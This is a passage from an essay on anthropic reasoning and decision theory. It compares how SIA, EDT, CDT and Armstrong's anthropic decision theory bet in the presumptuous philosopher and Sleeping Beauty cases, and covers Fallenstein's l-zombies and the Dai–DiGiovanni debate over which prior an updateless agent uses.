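Suppose the smaller cosmos contains n philosophers and the larger one contains 10¹² × n. Every philosopher in either cosmos can take the same bet, which wins $1 if the cosmos is the larger one and loses $L if it is the smaller one. They all choose alike, and each cares about their combined winnings.

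| Agent | Credence in the larger cosmos | Bettors she counts: larger, smaller | Odds she accepts, up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT with SIA | Nearly 1 | 1, 1 | 10¹²:1 |
| EDT without updating | 1/2 | 10¹² × n, n | 10¹²:1 |
| EDT with SIA | Nearly 1 | 10¹² × n, n | 10²⁴:1 |
| CDT without updating | 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1:1 |

These results are the same as in Sleeping Beauty, with a ratio of a trillion to one in place of two to one. The EDT agent who refuses to update does not share the philosopher's belief, but she bets as the philosopher does. She considers the physicists' question open, yet she will risk a billion dollars to win one dollar if the theory with more observers is true.

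In her case the bet has nothing to do with confidence. If she is wrong, n philosophers lose a billion dollars each, and if she is right, 10¹² × n philosophers gain a dollar each, which makes the total gain a thousand times the total loss. Judged by the prior, the policy is good for someone who cares only about the total. It looks unattractive for the same reason as the repugnant conclusion, since tiny benefits to a huge number of people outweigh ruin for a smaller number.

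Someone who rejects SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher should say whether they object to her beliefs or her actions. If they object to her actions, giving up the update doesn't help unless they also change her values or her decision theory.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong thinks values are what matter. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) assigns no self-locating probabilities. An ADT agent decides using its values, the probabilities an outsider would give to each world, and what it knows about how its decision is linked to other agents' decisions.

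He calls a restriction on what two agents might jointly do a "linking". A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two similar agents who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, each defects, and the belief turns out false. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking.

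To see how values affect the choice, suppose a fair coin determines who exists. On heads, either Beauty or her double, Snow White, exists, with equal probability, and on tails both do. Each woman who exists can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and both would make the same choice.

| What she cares about | Value of buying | Highest price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total winnings | ½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x | 67p |
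| Average winnings | ½ · (1 − x) − ½ · x | 50p |
| Herself, by physical identity | ½ · (1 − x) − ¼ · x | 67p |
| Herself, by psychological identity | ½ · (1 − x) − ½ · x | 50p |

A total utilitarian therefore pays what one would expect a thirder to pay, and an average utilitarian pays what one would expect of a halfer. What a selfish agent pays depends on what she counts as herself. If Beauty identifies with a particular body, she doesn't care about a loss in the heads world where only Snow White exists, so she counts a loss on heads only half the time. If she identifies with anyone who has her mind, she counts it every time. On tails, both kinds of selfish agent care about only one of the two women.

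An average utilitarian's decisions depend on which population she averages over, a difficulty that Armstrong calls closely analogous to SSA's reference class paradox. If the average also includes one bystander, Beauty will pay up to 57p, and with ten bystanders she will pay up to 65p. As the number of bystanders grows, her price approaches the total utilitarian's 67p.

In Bostrom's case, the theory implies that a philosopher who cares about total winnings should bet at a trillion to one, and that one who cares about the philosophers' average winnings should bet at even odds. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher also bets at even odds, but by his own treatment of Beauty, this holds only for psychological selfishness. A philosopher who identifies with one particular body might think that it was certain to exist in the larger cosmos and had a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing in the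 smaller. She then values the bet at ½ − ½ × 10⁻¹² × L, and accepts odds of a trillion to one for purely selfish reasons.

Armstrong treats the doomsday argument in the same way. The argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, because we would be unusually early humans if vast numbers were still to come. SIA cancels it by favouring the larger population. ADT reduces it to a preference of average utilitarians. Suppose an event with probability 1/2 would save humanity and make the total number of humans a thousand times larger. To an average utilitarian, a coupon that pays £1 if this event happens is worth about 1/500 as much as one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. This is because a pound adds less to the average when there are more people, not because she is pessimistic about humanity's chances.

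ADT explains the bets well, but it doesn't answer the physicists' question of which theory the experiment will support. It only determines how much to pay for different coupons, depending on one's values. Armstrong accepts this because he thinks probability is the wrong tool when people can't agree whether to count awakenings or experiments.

Armstrong's theory also needs an assumption that a defender of updating will reject. On Sunday, Beauty can bind her later selves to the best policy, but nobody existed before the universe to bind the philosopher. Armstrong therefore adds a principle he calls "irrelevant outside details", which says that agents facing the same choices, consequences and probabilities should decide alike however they came to be there. Creatures with no past should then bet as Beauty does. To motivate the principle, he supposes that Beauty has forgotten everything before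 Monday and asks whether she should pay to recover those memories before deciding. It seems she shouldn't. But someone who thinks plans bind only the people who made them will say that Sunday's commitment was the whole reason for betting that way, so the principle assumes much of what is in dispute.

### Reasoning as someone who may not exist

An agent that never updates avoids double counting, but *Operationalizing FDT* points out that this "effectively freezes your empirical views to your prior". After the experiment, the philosopher's credence in each cosmology is still 1/2. Her later bets depend on the result, as they would on a calculator reading, but she never comes to believe either theory.

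An agent that doesn't update relies heavily on its prior, and real agents don't have a prior fit for this. Lukas Finnveden, who argued from the white and black rooms that EDT agents shouldn't update on observations, finds this a serious difficulty for his own view. He can give a probability when asked a question, but his answers taken together would be inconsistent. He would have to reason to turn them into a coherent prior, and the case of the two proofs showed that updating on one's own reasoning can also lead to double counting. He doesn't know which kinds of reasoning avoid this problem.

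Benja Fallenstein also described a stranger problem using "l-zombies", short for "logical philosophical zombies". An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't. It can be pictured as a computer program that nobody ever runs. If someone did run it, it would go through all of that person's thoughts, including "I have experiences, so I must exist."

If the universe is fairly small, most possible people are l-zombies. Someone who refuses to update on anything can't use their own experiences as evidence that they exist, so they should conclude that they are almost certainly an l-zombie. Fallenstein rejects this conclusion, arguing that if everyone reasons "I think, therefore I am", the l-zombies are wrong, but the thought is true whenever it actually occurs to someone.

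That justifies the belief, but it doesn't always justify acting on it. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin that lands heads only once in a thousand times. It tells you the coin landed heads and asks you to choose whether humanity flourishes or perishes. If the coin had landed tails, it would have done the opposite of whatever it predicted you would choose on hearing "heads". A policy of choosing "flourish" therefore saves humanity one time in a thousand, while a policy of choosing "perish" saves it the other 999 times. On tails, the version of you who hears "heads" is an l-zombie, but what it would choose still determines what happens.

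Fallenstein therefore chooses "perish", but thinks one should feel deeply sad about it, because any real person who makes that choice lives in the world where humanity dies. He doesn't act on his belief that the coin landed heads, even though that belief is correct whenever anybody holds it.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies to updateless agents that there is no reason to give weight to a world that doesn't exist. If Fallenstein is right, the agent can't just assume that its own world is the one that exists, since an l-zombie would reason the same way. A defender of updating can answer that l-zombies don't reason at all and that real people know they have experiences. Fallenstein agrees about the experiences, so the remaining dispute is whether a decision belongs to the person making it or to the procedure that person shares with the l-zombie.

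### Are probabilities only summaries?

One response is that the frozen beliefs were never meant to describe the world. A commenter on *Operationalizing FDT* regards probabilities in general as a "lossy abstraction", and sees no mystery left once the agent has stopped updating and is choosing well. This is close to Christiano's view that beliefs are an output of the decision. On this account, it is a mistake to ask what the non-updating philosopher *really* thinks about the cosmos, because her "credences" are a rough description of parts of her policy.

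That description leaves out a lot, as the table of bets shows. Two philosophers with the same prior and the same evidence bet at different odds if one cares about a total and the other about an average. The first bets at a trillion to one and the second at even odds. If their credences only summarise their bets, their different ethics give them different credences about cosmology.

Carlsmith worries about the opposite danger, that an SIA believer who goes updateless will end up acting like someone who rejects SIA. Carl Shulman compared this to being a Democrat who opposes all of the Democrats' policies. Carlsmith replies that people with other values and other decision theories will still want to know whether the universe is large, and that a theory of evidence should help them answer that question. Fallenstein thinks updateless reasoning gives the right acts, but also wants, for its own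 sake, a picture of what the physical world is probably like. These replies suggest that the summary view answers a different question from the one the physicists were asking, though they don't show that the view is incoherent.

### Which moment's prior?

Wei Dai objected to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, arguing that hardly anyone will update once agents can make themselves updateless. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the essay, replied that nobody has bound him to be updateless.

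His answer seems right about the evidence. If everyone in a town set their clocks five minutes fast to avoid being late, a visitor who saw a thousand of them would learn something about the townspeople but nothing about the time. Similarly, the number of updateless agents is evidence of what their predecessors wanted from them.

Even so, an agent that combines EDT with SIA would replace itself if it could. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent maintains them over time, and they look for conditions under which the properties of various updateless agents tile. Whether a decision theory should have this feature is a separate question. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to judge whether an agent has won by any perspective other than the one it has when it chooses.

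Dai suggests as a compromise that updating may be correct for people with indexical values (values that refer to oneself), and that we happen to be among the few who have them. But he is unsure whether we should keep such values. In an earlier post, quoted in the exchange, he wonders whether to freeze our selfish values as they are, rewind them to some earlier state, or keep an "irrational" decision theory because we like having one that isn't too alien. DiGiovanni doesn't see why the values of most other agents should affect his own.

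An agent that decides to stop updating still has to choose which moment's beliefs it will use to judge policies. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory, notes that an agent that modifies itself is committed only to what it would have endorsed at the time of the change. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, suppose the agent learned at 20 that the coin had landed tails, became updateless at 30, and meets the predictor at 40. Given what it believed at 30, paying just loses $100, but given what it believed at 15, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950.

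DiGiovanni would use the prior from the moment of the change, but Dai asks what would stop someone from going back further. Suppose you resolve today that if you ever become convinced of updatelessness, you will adopt it with respect to *today's* prior. If you later become convinced, you might reason that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea, that your failure to make it was a historical accident, and that you can now act as if you had made it. Dai doesn't claim that you should do this. He argues that people are guided by philosophical ideas instead of a fixed decision theory, so no theory they already follow determines where to stop.

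DiGiovanni replies that there is no mistake to correct. A predecessor who didn't yet know who he would be might have wanted a different policy, but DiGiovanni doesn't share that predecessor's perspective. Another commenter objects even to letting one's present self decide for one's later selves, and asks whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had that power.

The odds that the presumptuous philosopher accepts depend greatly on when she becomes updateless. Suppose she follows EDT with SIA and becomes updateless at 30, using the prior she has then. She has already updated on her existence, so that prior favours the larger cosmos by a trillion to one. She also still counts every philosopher who bets as she does, so she accepts 10²⁴:1 for the rest of her life. To accept only 10¹²:1, she would have to go back further than Dai's fifteen-year-old, to a prior that doesn't take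 her existence into account and that she never held at any age.
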